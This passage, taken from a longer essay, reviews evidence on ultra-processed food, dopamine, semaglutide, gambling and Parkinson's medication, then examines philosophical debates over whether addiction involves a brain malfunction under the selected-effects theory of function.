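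*Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial with 55 overweight adults in England. Both diets followed official British advice on healthy eating, and each lasted eight weeks. People lost 2.06% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed diet, and they reported better control of their cravings on the minimally processed one. The researchers delivered every meal free, but 18% of participants dropped out while on the minimally processed diet and none while on the ultra-processed diet, as Louie notes.

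This doesn't look much like the escalation seen in rats with long daily access to cocaine. In Hall's first trial, people's intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 calories each day. *The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) tested more directly whether exposure increases appetite. Its 27 participants, aged 18 to 25, spent two weeks on a diet that was 81% ultra-processed and two weeks on a diet with no ultra-processed food, both in fixed amounts. They ate about the same amount at a buffet after each diet. Those under 22 ate more after the ultra-processed diet, but this was an exploratory comparison in a small group. Two weeks is also a short time for an addiction to develop.

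### A milkshake in the scanner

Many people think sugary, fatty foods are addictive because they trigger dopamine release, as drugs do. In *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable*, Darcey, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for this release in 50 adults. They injected a radioactive tracer that attaches to dopamine receptors. Dopamine released by the brain displaces some of the tracer, so a scanner detects less of it. Each person had one scan after an overnight fast and another half an hour after starting a 418-calorie milkshake.

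On average, the milkshake did not detectably change the tracer's binding, and fatter people did not respond differently from thinner ones. Stimulant drugs typically reduce binding by 10–20%, so the result is good evidence against a dopamine surge of that size. It is much weaker evidence that milkshakes are not addictive, because nicotine, one of the most addictive drugs people use, reduces binding by only about 5%, and some studies have failed to detect any effect.

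Carnell, Steele and colleagues (2023) did find a dopamine response in *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum*, but this was a small pilot study. Darcey and colleagues suspect that earlier positive results from small groups were due to chance. However, their own study excluded anyone with a history of disordered eating, so it left out the people most likely to call themselves addicted to food.

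### Is there such a thing as food addiction?

The American psychiatric manual lists binge-eating disorder, in which a person repeatedly eats unusually large amounts and feels unable to stop, but not food addiction. The psychologist Ashley Gearhardt and her colleagues think some overeating should also be classed as an addiction. Their Yale Food Addiction Scale adapts the manual's eleven criteria for drug problems into questions about food. A person qualifies if they have two or more symptoms and the eating causes distress or impairment. Darcey and colleagues cite an estimate that 14% of adults outside clinics qualify.

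In 2023 Gearhardt and Alexandra DiFeliceantonio argued that highly processed foods also meet the criteria the US Surgeon General used in 1988 to declare tobacco addictive. People use them compulsively, they alter mood, and people and animals will work to get them. Gearhardt and DiFeliceantonio added craving as another criterion. When Gearhardt's group asked people which foods they had trouble controlling, pizza and chocolate came near the top of the list and cucumber near the bottom. Paul Johnson and Paul Kenny reported in 2010 that rats given almost unlimited bacon and cheesecake for weeks kept eating these foods when a light warned of an electric shock, while rats without that history stopped.

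Critics such as Hisham Ziauddeen and Paul Fletcher reply that nobody has identified the addictive substance. Rats show the best-known signs of sugar addiction, including bingeing, when experimenters take food away for part of each day, but mostly not when sugar is always available. In 2014, Johannes Hebebrand and colleagues proposed the term "eating addiction" instead, because the evidence points to a behaviour rather than a chemical. Gearhardt's comparison with tobacco is a reasonable answer to critics who want a single substance identified. A cigarette is also a manufactured product whose design affects how fast it delivers its reward, and doctors knew that smoking was hard to give up before they agreed on why.

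The questionnaire can't settle the dispute because, like the criteria it copies, it doesn't show which mechanism is responsible. Gearhardt has a good case that some people's eating behaviourally resembles addiction, but the case that food acts on them as a drug does is much weaker. Testing Hall's four diets on people who score high on her scale would help. If they stopped bingeing when only the calories per gram fell, calling their eating an addiction would explain little about why they binged.

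### Three explanations of overeating

Appetite may be working as it always has, but in a place where food never runs out. People respond to the calories in what they eat. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis* reanalysed the meals from Hall's first trial and found that people took smaller portions of the most energy-rich ones. Their protein intake also differed by no more than 2 calories a day between the two diets. If people eat until they get a certain amount of protein, diluting the protein with starch and fat will make them eat more in total. Hall and colleagues calculate that this could account for at most half of the extra eating.

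*Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues, 2025) reports further signs that people chose sensibly in the same meals. They tended to combine foods so that fat and carbohydrate supplied roughly equal energy, and these meals also had the most calories. That preference would be useful when food is scarce. On the unprocessed diet, people ate 57% more food by weight, much of it fruit and vegetables. Brunstrom and colleagues suggest that they were giving up some calories to get vitamins and minerals. This is less convincing, because nobody varied the vitamin content of the food, and people may have eaten 99% of their blueberries just because they liked the taste.

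A different explanation is that modern foods mislead appetite by separating taste from nutrient content. The gut detects nutrients after a meal and signals the brain, which learns to value the flavours that came with them. In 2017 Dana Small's group gave people equally sweet drinks with different amounts of a nearly tasteless carbohydrate. People came to like a flavour most when the drink's calories matched its sweetness, and less when the drink had more calories than that. An appetite that learns this way could go wrong when sweetness no longer indicates how much energy a food contains.

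Dolan (2026), in *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin*, describes a newer trial in which 57 adults ate an ultra-processed meal and a whole-food meal matched on a dozen nutritional measures. The ultra-processed meal caused a larger rise in insulin. This metabolic difference was also associated with how the brain's reward areas responded to pictures of food, although people liked both kinds of food equally and offered to pay similar amounts for them. So the body can respond to processing that people don't notice. Whether this response makes anyone overeat remains to be tested.

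The regulation of body weight may also have changed. Hall and colleagues followed 14 contestants from an American weight-loss show, who had lost an average of 58 kg. Six years later they had regained 41 kg, and at rest they burned about 500 fewer calories a day than expected for people of their size and age. Obese people usually have plenty of leptin, the hormone whose receptors are faulty in the db/db mouse, but it no longer restrains their eating much. Changes may begin within days of overeating. In an experiment summarized by Food and Behaviour Research, a British charity, five days of overeating altered the brain's response to insulin in healthy men and disrupted their learning from reward.

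These explanations can apply to different stages of the same person's life. Hall's participants were on average only slightly overweight, and they lost weight without trying as soon as their food changed, which fits a normal appetite. Dicken's participants weighed 89 kg on average and would have had to lose about 21 kg to leave the overweight range, but they lost less than 2 kg in eight weeks on the better diet. They might have lost more in a longer trial. Still, a normal appetite could explain how people gain weight, and altered regulation could explain why they have such trouble losing it.

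Altered regulation is not necessarily a malfunction either. A thermostat turned up to 25 degrees still controls the temperature, and a body that defends a higher weight may still be regulating its weight.

### A drug for eating and for drinking

Semaglutide imitates GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. The natural hormone lasts only minutes in the blood, but semaglutide lasts long enough to be injected once a week. In a 2021 trial of 1,961 overweight or obese adults, those who took it lost 14.9% of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4% on placebo. In a smaller trial, people who had taken it for 20 weeks ate 35% fewer calories at a test lunch than those on placebo. The effect depends on continuing to take the drug. People who were switched to placebo after 20 weeks regained about 7% of their weight over the next 48 weeks, while those who stayed on semaglutide lost another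 8%.

Some patients said they had also lost interest in alcohol. Christian Hendershot and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 48 adults who had alcohol use disorder. After nine weeks, those on semaglutide drank less in a laboratory session than those on placebo. They also reported less craving and fewer drinks per drinking day, though not fewer drinking days. An earlier trial of a related drug, exenatide, found no significant overall reduction in heavy drinking among 127 patients.

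Even if semaglutide reduces both overeating and drinking, the two may not have the same cause. Aspirin both relieves headaches and prevents blood clots, though these are different problems. Semaglutide slows the emptying of the stomach and often causes nausea, and either effect might reduce drinking as well as eating. Alcohol also contains calories, so people might drink less because they are less hungry. A better test would use an addictive drug that has no calories and doesn't pass through the stomach. In rats, GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide reduce the intake of cocaine and nicotine, which suggests a more general effect on reward. The human results are less encouraging. In a Swiss trial of 255 smokers who were trying to quit, 63% of those on dulaglutide, a related drug, were not smoking after twelve weeks, compared with 65% on placebo.

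Even if one drug reduced every kind of craving, that would not show that the cravings had a common fault behind them, because the drug might act on a pathway that all cravings use, including healthy ones. The success of semaglutide also does not show that a patient's appetite was malfunctioning, since medicines can suppress normal functions too, as morphine suppresses pain in surgery.

### Rewards that come at random

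Gambling involves no drug, yet the American manual puts it in the same chapter as drug addiction. Much of the explanation for why people keep gambling goes back to B. F. Skinner's experiments on when to reward an animal. If every tenth press of a lever brings food, a pigeon or rat pauses after each reward before pressing again. If each press has a one in ten chance of bringing food (a variable-ratio schedule), the animal presses fast and steadily, and keeps pressing long after the food stops.

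This persistence partly reflects the fact that, when rewards are irregular, a single loss is weak evidence that the odds have changed. If every press has always been rewarded, one failure is a clear sign of a change. But if each press has a one in ten chance of winning, 20 presses in a row will all lose 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and the chance of an unbroken run of losses doesn't fall below 1% until the 44th press. An animal that gave up sooner would often abandon a good source of food.

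A slot machine, however, keeps paying, but less than the gambler stakes, and the gambler has thousands of spins to learn this. If it returns 90% of the money staked, someone who bets a dollar on each of 600 spins an hour loses about $60 an hour. A learner that adjusts its expectations by reward prediction error should eventually give the machine a negative value and stop playing, so random rewards alone do not explain why some gamblers continue until they are ruined.

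Healthy animals can prefer a losing gamble. In 2011 Thomas Zentall and Jessica Stagner let pigeons choose between a sure three pellets and a one in five chance of ten, an average of two. A coloured light showed at once whether the birds had won. The pigeons usually chose the gamble, but when the lights no longer predicted the outcome, they chose the sure three pellets instead. They seem to have been attracted by the signal for ten pellets and to have taken little account of how rarely it appeared. In the wild, an animal that follows up a promising sign often finds more such signs, but in the experiment choosing the gamble did not make the winning light more common.

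Slot machines add near misses, such as two cherries with the third just above the line. Luke Clark and colleagues found in 2009 that near misses felt worse than ordinary losses but made people keener to continue, at least when they had picked the winning symbol themselves. Near misses also activated some of the brain areas that respond to wins. Some designers have made near misses more frequent than chance by placing blanks next to the jackpot symbol and making those blanks come up often. The evidence that near misses keep people playing is mixed. Some experiments found that players persisted longer with a moderate number of them, but Jeffrey Pisklak and colleagues (2020) reviewed the evidence, ran new tests, and found little sign of the effect.

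Another feature that may matter more is that machines that take many small bets at once can flash lights and play music even when a player stakes a dollar and wins back only 20 cents. Mike Dixon's group found that these losses produced much the same bodily arousal as real wins. A learner that treats the music as a reward would greatly overestimate how much the machine pays out.

### Gambling that begins with a prescription

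In Parkinson's disease, many of the cells that make dopamine die, and movement becomes slow and stiff. Dopamine agonists such as pramipexole treat this by activating dopamine receptors directly. Some patients who take them begin to gamble compulsively, as Robinson and Berridge noted, and others begin to shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues surveyed 3,090 patients in 2010 and found at least one such problem in 17% of those on an agonist and 7% of the rest. A French study that followed 411 patients estimated that about 52% of those who had ever taken an agonist would develop such a problem within five years, compared with 12% of those who had not.

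Parkinson's disease alone does not explain these problems. Newly diagnosed patients who have taken no medicine have them about as often as healthy people do. People without Parkinson's who take agonists for restless legs sometimes begin to gamble too. When patients stop the medicine, the gambling usually fades over the following months, although some find it hard to stop taking it because withdrawal makes them anxious and depressed.

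One plausible mechanism is that the medicine weakens learning from losses. A drug that keeps dopamine receptors active may mask the drop in dopamine neurons' firing that normally occurs when an expected reward doesn't come. In 2004 Michael Frank and colleagues found that Parkinson's patients learned better from good outcomes when on dopamine medicines and better from bad outcomes when off them.

A small bias of this kind can be enough. Suppose a machine costs 1 to play and pays 9 one time in ten, so that each spin leaves the player either 8 up or 1 down. Let w be the weight the brain gives to disappointments compared with pleasant surprises. The learned value of a spin, V, settles where the two kinds of correction balance:

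0.1 × (8 − V) = w × 0.9 × (V + 1)

If w is 1, V is −0.10, which is the true average loss, and the player learns to leave. If w falls to 0.8, V becomes +0.10, so the machine seems worth playing, and further experience will not correct the mistake.

Ordinary compulsive gamblers might make the same error without any medicine. The error could come from a machine that disguises losses as wins, even in a brain that learns perfectly well, or from an inborn tendency to learn more from wins. Twin studies suggest that genes account for roughly half of the variation in the risk of gambling problems. But brain scans of compulsive gamblers have mostly not found the low levels of dopamine receptors that are common in people addicted to cocaine or alcohol. Drugs may therefore cause some of that deficit, which would make it a poor explanation for compulsive behaviour in general.

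The clearest difference between the two gamblers is that doctors can remove the cause of one man's compulsion. The patient began gambling compulsively after he started taking a medicine, and the behaviour generally ends some time after the medicine is stopped. While he takes it, some part of his brain probably can't register losses as it should, even if his dopamine neurons are signalling them correctly. The other man's compulsion comes from years of learning and perhaps a predisposition, neither of which doctors can withdraw. It is also usually narrower than the patient's, which may include shopping and sex as well as gambling. But the medicine doesn't fully explain the patient's behaviour, since many people take it without gambling, and his losses also depend on having access to slot machines or other ways to gamble.

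For ordinary gamblers, the closest equivalent to withdrawing the medicine is removing the machines. Norway removed every slot machine from its shops and cafés in July 2007. In later surveys, people reported gambling less and having fewer problems. Calls to the national helpline also fell, and there was no clear sign that players had moved to other games. However, surveys easily miss the worst-affected gamblers, and most of them can now use an online casino on their phones.

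## What the selected-effects theory says about addiction

The selected-effects theory holds that the function of a part of the brain is whatever selection favoured it for doing. This offers a way to decide whether an addicted person's brain is malfunctioning or whether, as perhaps with a gambler who stops once the slot machines are taken away, nothing was ever wrong with it. The theory supports a simple argument that heroin causes no malfunction in the brain of someone who has just started using it. It is much harder to say whether that argument still works after ten years of use.

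### The argument that nothing is broken

The argument has three premises:

1. A mechanism malfunctions only if it could not do its job in the conditions in which it evolved.
2. A new user's reward mechanisms could do their job in those conditions.
3. Those conditions did not include injected heroin.

It follows that the new user's reward mechanisms are not malfunctioning, however much harm they lead him into.

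The argument for the first premise is that a part can fail to do its job even when nothing is wrong with it. Garson, in *The Developmental Plasticity Challenge to Wakefield's View*, gives the example of a blindfolded man. His eyes can't do their job, which is to see, but nothing is wrong with them. A malfunction has to come from the part itself, not from its surroundings.

The conclusion follows logically without the claim that heroin is new, but that claim explains why a sound mechanism does so much damage, and it supports the second premise. If our ancestors had injected heroin for a million years, coping with it might have become part of the mechanism's function, and a mechanism that couldn't cope would be failing in the conditions in which it evolved.

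The philosopher Hanna Pickard doubts that drugs are new enough to make addiction an evolutionary mismatch. In The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics symposium special issue on The Biology of Desire by Marc Lewis*, she cited the theory of Hagen and his colleagues that humans evolved to take small doses of plant poisons. Jerome Wakefield replied there that today's quantities and purity are new even if the substances are not, which seems right for injected heroin. He added that Hagen's group say they are explaining why people first seek drugs, not why they become addicted.

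### Levy on self-control and Lewis on learning

The philosopher Neil Levy uses this kind of reasoning against the view that addiction is a brain disease. If mismatch explains addiction, he argues, then the brain mechanisms involved are "functioning as they are designed to". People used opium nearly 6,000 years ago and brewed beer before that, but Levy thinks few could get enough of either to cause serious trouble until people settled down and built cities. We therefore never evolved a special mechanism for refusing drugs. We have to rely on general self-control, which Levy thinks is limited and easily exhausted.

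Levy relied on the psychologists Roy Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs for the idea that self-control runs out. They held that each act of self-control uses up some of a limited resource, so that people do worse at the next task that needs it. Many small experiments seemed to show this, but much larger ones done after Levy wrote in 2013 did not. In 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues repeated one of the experiments in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 people and found almost no effect. Vohs led another test, published in 2021, with about 3,500 people in 36 laboratories, and the effect was again close to zero.

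Levy's argument doesn't depend on this idea. It requires only that general self-control often fails against heroin, and the many users who try to quit and fail are enough evidence of that. But without this idea, Levy needs a different explanation of why self-control fails.

Levy also grants that an addict's dopamine system may be dysfunctional, which is a more serious difficulty. The system's role is to signal how valuable things are, and a drug makes it signal that every dose was better than expected. Levy concludes that the system misrepresents the drug's value and is therefore pathological.

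This doesn't follow if a system malfunctions only when it couldn't do its job in ancestral conditions. A kitchen scale gives a false reading when someone leans on it, but it isn't broken, because it will be accurate again when the person lets go. Similarly, if the dopamine system assigns too high a value to heroin only because heroin is acting on it, the system isn't malfunctioning. Levy says only that the system no longer plays its role "at least in response to drugs" and the cues for them. To establish a malfunction, one would have to show that the system also assigns the wrong value to food or company, and that it continues to do so after the drug has gone.

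In *Addiction and the Brain*, the neuroscientist Marc Lewis (2017) relies less on the newness of drugs. He argues that brains evolved to change with experience, and that they change fastest when the experience involves strong feelings. In his view, addiction is a habit that someone learns by repeatedly pursuing a very attractive goal. The learning goes unusually deep because the reward wears off within hours and leaves the person wanting more.

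Lewis offers an ordinary explanation for each brain change that supporters of the disease view cite. As drug use becomes automatic, control over it moves from the lower part of the striatum, a region that drives the pursuit of rewards, to the upper part. The same thing happens with other habits, including eating, and the leading researchers on this shift call it "nothing aberrant or unusual". Long-term users also lose grey matter in the prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning and restraint. Lewis suggests that the brain is pruning connections it no longer uses, as it does throughout childhood. He cites evidence that grey matter returns to normal within six months to a year of abstinence and later exceeds it. He also argues that if addiction is a disease, then love apparently is too, since people in love are also obsessive, exaggerate the other person's merits and ignore the future, and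 dopamine seems to be involved in both.

The grey matter evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who stay off drugs for a year may have differed from other users before they stopped. The larger problem is that a normal process can produce a part that doesn't work. A broken leg heals by normal growth, but if the bones are out of line, it may heal crooked and never bear weight properly. Similarly, normal learning might leave a person unable to choose well. Lewis partly accepts this, since he allows that some brain changes in addiction may be both learning and pathology.

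### Wakefield and the gosling

Wakefield's harmful dysfunction analysis sets two conditions for a disorder. As *Defining mental disorder* quotes him, a disorder must harm the person by the standards of their culture. It must also result from some internal mechanism failing to perform the function for which it evolved.

Neither condition is enough without the other. Some people are born with their heart and other organs on the opposite side from usual. Burdman (2025), in *On the Grounds for Calling Addiction a Disease*, describes this as development gone wrong, but most of these people are never harmed by it, so it is arguably not a disease. Garson gives the example of membership of the American Nazi Party, which is socially deviant but doesn't make anyone mentally ill. The requirement of a failed function is meant to stop psychiatrists from calling people ill merely because society dislikes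 what they do.

A condition also isn't harmful just because a society condemns it. In *Addiction, the concept of disorder, and pathways to harm*, Wakefield (2013) imagines that runaway slaves had a slight brain dysfunction that made them less willing to tolerate oppression. Their masters would have called the result harmful, but they would have been wrong, so the slaves would have had no disorder.

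Wakefield's argument about addiction depends on the example of a gosling that hatches near a fox and becomes attached to it. Neuroskeptic (2020) explains his reasoning in *Mental Disorder in a Healthy Brain*. If the gosling had not become attached to the fox, that would have been a sign of a fault in its brain. But although the cause was external, the gosling now has an internal problem. Even if it never meets another fox, it will still fail to follow its mother and will probably starve.

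Wakefield thinks that the mechanisms we use to make choices did not evolve to handle drugs, and that in some people drugs stop these mechanisms from working properly. He considers this a mental disorder without a brain disorder. He therefore agrees both with people who say that addiction is a medical condition and with those who say that the addict's brain is normal.

Pickard objects that addicts respond to incentives, so their drug use is a choice and cannot be the involuntary symptom of a disease. Wakefield has a good answer, which is that addiction biases choice without abolishing it. He had a frozen shoulder when he wrote, and his doctor had prescribed "aggressive stretching", which meant making the movements that his condition impaired. An addict can likewise use an impaired ability to choose in order to recover it.

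It is harder to say what the impairment is. Kent Berridge suggests that addicts' cravings are pathologically strong, but he also says that starvation would make any of us crave food as much. Wakefield therefore thinks that a craving's strength doesn't show that it is disordered. A panic attack in a grocery queue may be no more intense than the fear of someone dangling from a cliff, but it is disordered because it occurs without the kind of danger that fear evolved to deal with. Wakefield's view fits Lehmann's finding that rats' dopamine neurons responded about equally to cues for an opioid and for sugar water.

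On the same grounds, Wakefield (2017) argues in *Can the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis Explain Why Addiction is a Medical Disorder?* that addiction is a disorder because people become sensitized to things the brain was not designed to handle. That reasoning would also count the male jewel beetle as disordered, since he responds strongly to something his brain was not designed to handle, yet nothing in him is broken. A panic attack in a harmless place suggests a fault because a working fear mechanism would not activate there. The corresponding evidence for addiction would be problems that continue where there are no drugs, as the gosling's problems continue where there are no foxes.

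The claim that the addict's brain is normal also needs qualifying. Wakefield compares the mind to software, which can fail on a computer with no faulty circuits. But people design programs separately from computers, whereas selection shaped minds and brains together. If a person's mechanisms of choice cannot do what they evolved to do, it is hard to see how the brain tissue that carries out those choices could be doing its job. Burdman, following the philosopher Anneli Jefferson, similarly argues that if we can identify the brain process underlying a psychological dysfunction, we may call that process a brain dysfunction too, even if nobody could have recognized it as one from a brain scan. Wakefield himself wrote in 2017 that extreme sensitization to opiates or alcohol is "a dysfunction of the brain". His later claim that the addict's brain is normal is easiest to accept as a claim about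 how addiction starts, which is through normal learning and without any injury.

### Never exposed, or sent back now

Neuroskeptic quotes Wakefield as writing that "most addicted individuals would be fine in evolutionarily expectable environments". This could mean that they would have been well if they had never encountered the drug, or that they would be well if they were moved now to an environment like that of their ancestors. The two claims are easy to confuse, but one could be true even if the other is false.

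| Case | Well if never exposed? | Well if sent back now? |
|---|---|---|
| Jewel beetle on a bottle | Yes | Yes |
| Gosling attached to a fox | Yes | No |
| Man after his first dose of heroin | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Man after ten years of heroin | Probably | Unclear |

Wakefield must mean that addicts would have been well without exposure. If they would also be well as soon as they were away from the drug, they would be like the beetle, and the comparison with the gosling would fail. But having been healthy before does not show that a person is healthy now.

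We can't observe heroin users in the environment humans evolved in, but soldiers who returned from Vietnam went through a similar change of environment. Few of those who had been addicted became addicted again, although they could have found heroin in America. In this respect, most of them resembled the beetle more than the gosling. However, they had generally used heroin for months rather than years, so we can learn little from them about someone who has injected it for ten years.

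After withdrawal, such a man might still crave heroin whenever something reminded him of it, but he would have fewer reminders and no heroin to find. Levy points out that a heavy drinker who stopped many years ago may keep the brain changes of addiction without being impaired. A weakness for a drug he can't get wouldn't stop the man's brain from doing what it evolved to do. It would be different if he had lost interest in food and company, or could no longer restrain himself in a quarrel.

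The evidence on lasting damage is unclear. Burdman accepts that years of heavy use, particularly of alcohol and stimulants, can harm the prefrontal cortex. But researchers rarely have scans from before people took drugs, so some of the brain differences they find in users may have been there already, for example in people who were always impulsive. And where drugs have poisoned the brain, the damage may be a result of addiction rather than the addiction itself. Blithikioti, Fried and Albanese (2025), in *Reevaluating the brain disease model of addiction*, consider the empirical support for the disease model weak.

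An experiment with rats could avoid the problem of earlier differences. Researchers would give heroin to randomly chosen rats for several months, then move all the rats to a large drug-free enclosure where they have to find food, avoid danger and compete for mates. If the rats given heroin did as well as the others, Wakefield's comparison with the gosling would look mistaken, at least for rats.

An organism can do badly in conditions that many of its ancestors lived in, even if no part of it has malfunctioned. Garson's main example is *Daphnia*, a water flea. If it grows up near predators, it develops a helmet-shaped head that is hard to swallow. The helmet requires extra food and slows the animal down, so if the predators then disappear, it does worse than water fleas without helmets. Many of its ancestors lived in these conditions too, yet every part of it has developed as selection shaped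 it to.

Garson thinks mental disorders could arise in the same way, without any dysfunction. Richters and Hinshaw (1999), in *The Abduction of Disorder in Psychiatry*, had already described a boy who becomes aggressive in an abusive home, where aggression protects him, and stays aggressive after he moves to a kind one. They believe he has a mental disorder although nothing in him is dysfunctional. Garson is also unpersuaded by Wakefield's gosling example. In an earlier version, the gosling imprinted on a porcupine, and Garson denies that its disposition to follow the porcupine is a dysfunction.

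Selection favoured the water flea's helmet because it protected ancestral water fleas from predators, but no ancestral gosling did better by following a fox. In this respect, though, heroin craving is more like the gosling's attachment than the helmet, unless a craving can acquire a function of its own through learning.

### Diseases and accessible environments

Pickard observes in *Addiction and the meaning of disease* that few people on either side of the debate have said what a brain disease is. Levy, one of the few who have, holds that a brain dysfunction is a disease only if it would impair the person in almost any accessible environment. Whether an environment is accessible depends on how much money it would take to create and on the social and moral drawbacks of creating it.

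The condition is meant to exclude cases in which society, rather than the person, should change. Levy's example is homosexuality. Even if a biological dysfunction turned out to cause it, it would not be a disease, because the suffering comes from other people's hostility. Alzheimer's disease impairs people almost anywhere, but Levy thinks addiction does not. Most people addicted to caffeine come to no harm, and even some heroin users with a safe and reliable supply may live reasonably well.

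Wakefield objects that whether someone has a disorder is a separate question from whether to treat the person or the surroundings. People with phenylketonuria, an inherited disease, cannot process one component of protein, and doctors treat them by changing their diet. Moving away might cure both a New Yorker with a pollen allergy and an Arizonan with a phobia of snakes, but we still say they have disorders.

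Levy accepts that if society could easily protect people with peanut allergies from harm, their allergy would not be a disease. He suggests that this may sound odd partly because avoiding peanuts is currently a considerable burden. Wakefield replies that almost any social change is at least as burdensome as protecting people from peanuts. If that burden is enough to make an environment inaccessible, then hardly any environment is accessible, and the condition excludes almost nothing.

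Levy also appeals to dyslexia, which was not a disease before people invented writing. He says that if we could remove its harm at no cost, it would not be a disease today either. Wakefield agrees that dyslexia would stop being a disorder if we actually removed the harm. His best objection is that Levy's condition implies it would stop being one as soon as we could remove the harm, even if we did nothing and dyslexic children went on failing at school.

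Burdman doubts that better surroundings would make addiction harmless. Heavy drinking damages the body in any society, and removing every reminder of a drug seems unrealistic because even the time of day can set off a craving.

Wakefield and Levy both assume that the addicted brain contains a dysfunction. They disagree about Levy's condition that a dysfunction must do harm in every environment to count as a disease, and Wakefield seems to have the stronger argument. A heroin user's surroundings may determine whether he is ill, but we can't use Levy's condition to establish whether any part of him has malfunctioned.

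### Does selection history settle the matter?

The philosopher Matthew Kern thinks that in some cases nothing about our evolutionary past could tell us whether a part has failed. Kern (2025), in *Functional Indeterminacy, Addiction, and the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis*, argues in five steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that the selected-effects theory gives the right account of function for psychiatry.
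2. A trait has had various effects on survival and reproduction, in various environments, and one can describe them in more or less detail. The evidence may therefore support more than one description of its function.
3. If so, the trait may be functional on one description and dysfunctional on another, and it is unclear whether Wakefield's requirement of a failed function is met.
4. In such cases, theorists' values often determine which description they choose.
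5. So facts alone cannot settle whether there is a dysfunction, and value judgements enter from the start.

Kern assumes the selected-effects theory for the sake of argument, because Wakefield accepts it. The second step rests on two kinds of case. In one, the same trait has both benefits and costs. The capacity for abstract thought helped our ancestors cooperate and make tools, but it also let them foresee their own deaths, which may have made them anxious. The function of abstract thought is still clear, because on this theory a trait's function is the effect that selection favoured, and a cost that came with it is a side effect.

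The other kind of case, in which one effect leads to another, is more troublesome. Kern takes an example from Karen Neander, in which a change in antelopes' haemoglobin let them take up more oxygen, which let them live at higher altitudes and so leave more descendants. All three effects help explain why the new haemoglobin spread, so each could count as its function. Similarly, the dopamine system's function could be described as signalling unexpected rewards, teaching animals what things are worth, or getting them to food and mates.

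Showing that these descriptions give conflicting verdicts takes a further argument. They all imply that a new heroin user's dopamine system has not malfunctioned, because it could still signal rewards, teach him their worth and lead him to food if he were in the conditions in which it evolved. The descriptions conflict only when a part can still produce its immediate effect but can no longer produce the more distant ones, even in suitable surroundings.

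The gosling is a better example of this than any of Kern's. After it has attached itself to the fox, some mechanism in its brain makes it follow the animal it is attached to. The mechanism works if that is its whole function, but if its function is to keep the gosling near its mother, it cannot perform that function, even in a meadow without foxes. Wakefield and Garson agree on all the facts about the gosling but disagree about whether it has a dysfunction, because they describe the function differently. A man who has used heroin for ten years may be in the same position if his brain still learns from rewards correctly, but what it has already learned keeps him from eating and looking after himself.

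Kern describes three ways values might decide such cases. First, addictive learning resembles ordinary learning, so an observer can call the result either a habit or a disease. Second, cravings and brain changes vary by degrees, so someone has to decide how much is too much, as doctors do with blood pressure and with tumours on the borderline of cancer. Third, when a drug exploits a mechanism, the fault could lie in the mechanism or outside it. Kern notes that a drug can probably take over the mechanisms of pleasure and desire only if they still work, which suggests that they are sound. But an observer's judgement may also depend on whether people disapprove of the drug, as they do of methamphetamine but not of caffeine.

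These are plausible explanations of why observers make mistakes or disagree, but they don't show that there is no fact of the matter. A borderline case of high blood pressure doesn't make a severe one doubtful, and public disapproval of methamphetamine has no bearing on what dopamine neurons evolved to do. Kern's conclusion is strongest where two descriptions fit the history equally well but lead to opposite conclusions about malfunction, as they do for the gosling. Kern claims only that some hard cases of this kind exist, and the argument for that claim succeeds unless there is a principled way to choose between the descriptions.

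Wakefield answers that psychiatry can leave the problem to biology. Once biologists have used evolutionary theory to determine the functions, however they deal with the uncertainty, he argues that "disorder can be defined with adequate determinacy from there". Kern agrees that psychiatry is no worse off than the rest of medicine. But this reply doesn't help with the heroin user. Biologists can usually study a heart without deciding whether its function is to beat or to circulate blood, but whether a long-term addict's condition is a malfunction may depend on that kind of decision.

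### Keeping to the nearest effect

If a part's functions are always its nearest effects, as Fagerberg and Garson hold, the uncertainty disappears. The mechanism that makes a gosling attach itself then has the function of fixing on the first large, suitably moving object. Garson prefers such descriptions partly because they help doctors find the part that needs repair. Garson adds that Wakefield appears to accept the same rule elsewhere, and so should not attribute a dysfunction to the gosling that attached itself to a porcupine.

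Kern replies that some fields, including evolutionary psychiatry, need to ascribe more distant functions in their explanations. Kern also suggests that Garson's point about repair relies on valuing usefulness to doctors. It does, but that value is harmless, because doctors who want to know which part to repair can adopt the rule without first deciding whether they approve of heroin. They will then reach the same answer for methamphetamine as for caffeine.

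By this rule, most of the brain is not malfunctioning when it responds to heroin. Opioids quiet certain neurons that normally restrain the dopamine neurons, so the dopamine neurons fire more. Each cell is responding as it should to the chemicals that reach it. The dopamine neurons may still be an exception, because in Lehmann's rats they came to respond more strongly even to a tone that predicted nothing. If their immediate job is to respond to signs of reward, this could be a malfunction, provided that it lasts after the opioid has gone.

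The rule is much harder to apply to choice, which is where Wakefield locates the disorder. If the immediate function of the mechanisms of choice is to select whatever the person values most at the moment, an addict's mechanisms work properly. If it is to weigh present rewards against future ones within certain limits, they may have failed. Nobody has broken choice down into components as physiologists have done for blood circulation, so we don't yet know what its immediate effects are. Burdman proposes that a severe loss of control over one's behaviour is enough to indicate psychological dysfunction, even if its causes differ from one addict to the next. This is a reasonable guide to whom doctors should treat, but on the selected-effects theory it leaves open whether any mechanism has lost the ability to do what it evolved for, because a sound mechanism can produce the same behaviour in an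 environment it didn't evolve for.

Matthewson and Griffiths describe four ways in which an organism can go wrong biologically, not all of which involve a malfunction. A mouse with faulty leptin receptors has gone wrong, but so have male glow-worms that cannot find mates among the lights of a town. On this view, something can be biologically wrong with a heroin user in his first month, when his reward mechanisms still work properly, and something different may be wrong ten years later. The treatments may differ too. Changing his surroundings could be enough at first, as switching off the lights would be for the glow-worms, but it would not repair a faulty receptor.

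## Can a craving acquire a function of its own?

No ancestor of ours left more descendants by craving heroin, so evolution cannot have given the craving a function. But a kind of selection also takes place within a single life, as the brain keeps some connections between neurons because of what they do and loses others. If that kind of history can create functions, then ten years of heroin may have left a user with connections whose function is to make him take it. Those connections would be functioning normally when he gives in to a craving.

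### Connections that outlast their rivals

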